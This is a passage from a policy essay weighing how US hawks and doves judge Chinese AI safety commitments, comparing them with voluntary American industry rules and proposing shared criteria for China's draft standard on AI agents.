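The hawks say less about what would change their minds. Neither Trump's interview nor McGuire's remarks, as reported, include a test that China could pass. McGuire's reasoning implies that the competition would have to change, for instance if China stopped believing it could catch up, and no safety promise would bring that about. Trump's complaint implies that a Chinese guardrail would impress him. But he told leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, so he would be asking China for something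 he rejects at home.

American laboratories would pass some of these tests comfortably and fail others. They do better on published frameworks and candor after accidents. They would fail a demand for binding federal rules, since the accord that Trump and technology executives reached in September 2026 is voluntary. They would also fail the strictest test hawks could set for China, proof that a company has no stronger model in reserve. Thorbecke mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and Beijing cannot inspect those models.

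A hawk can reply that Americans at least heard about those employees. Reporters, courts and legislators can expose an American company that breaks its word, but the same fears inside a Chinese laboratory might never become public. That difference justifies asking for more outside checking in China. Still, exposure does not always lead to restraint. In a September 2026 AP-NORC survey cited by IBTimes UK, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, yet the federal government still left the companies to police themselves.

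Hawks and doves could both commit to criteria for judging China's draft standard for AI agents before the text is final. Hawks could name the tests it would have to require to be credible, and doves could name the omissions they would count as failure. Each side should then be willing to apply its own criteria to an American law.
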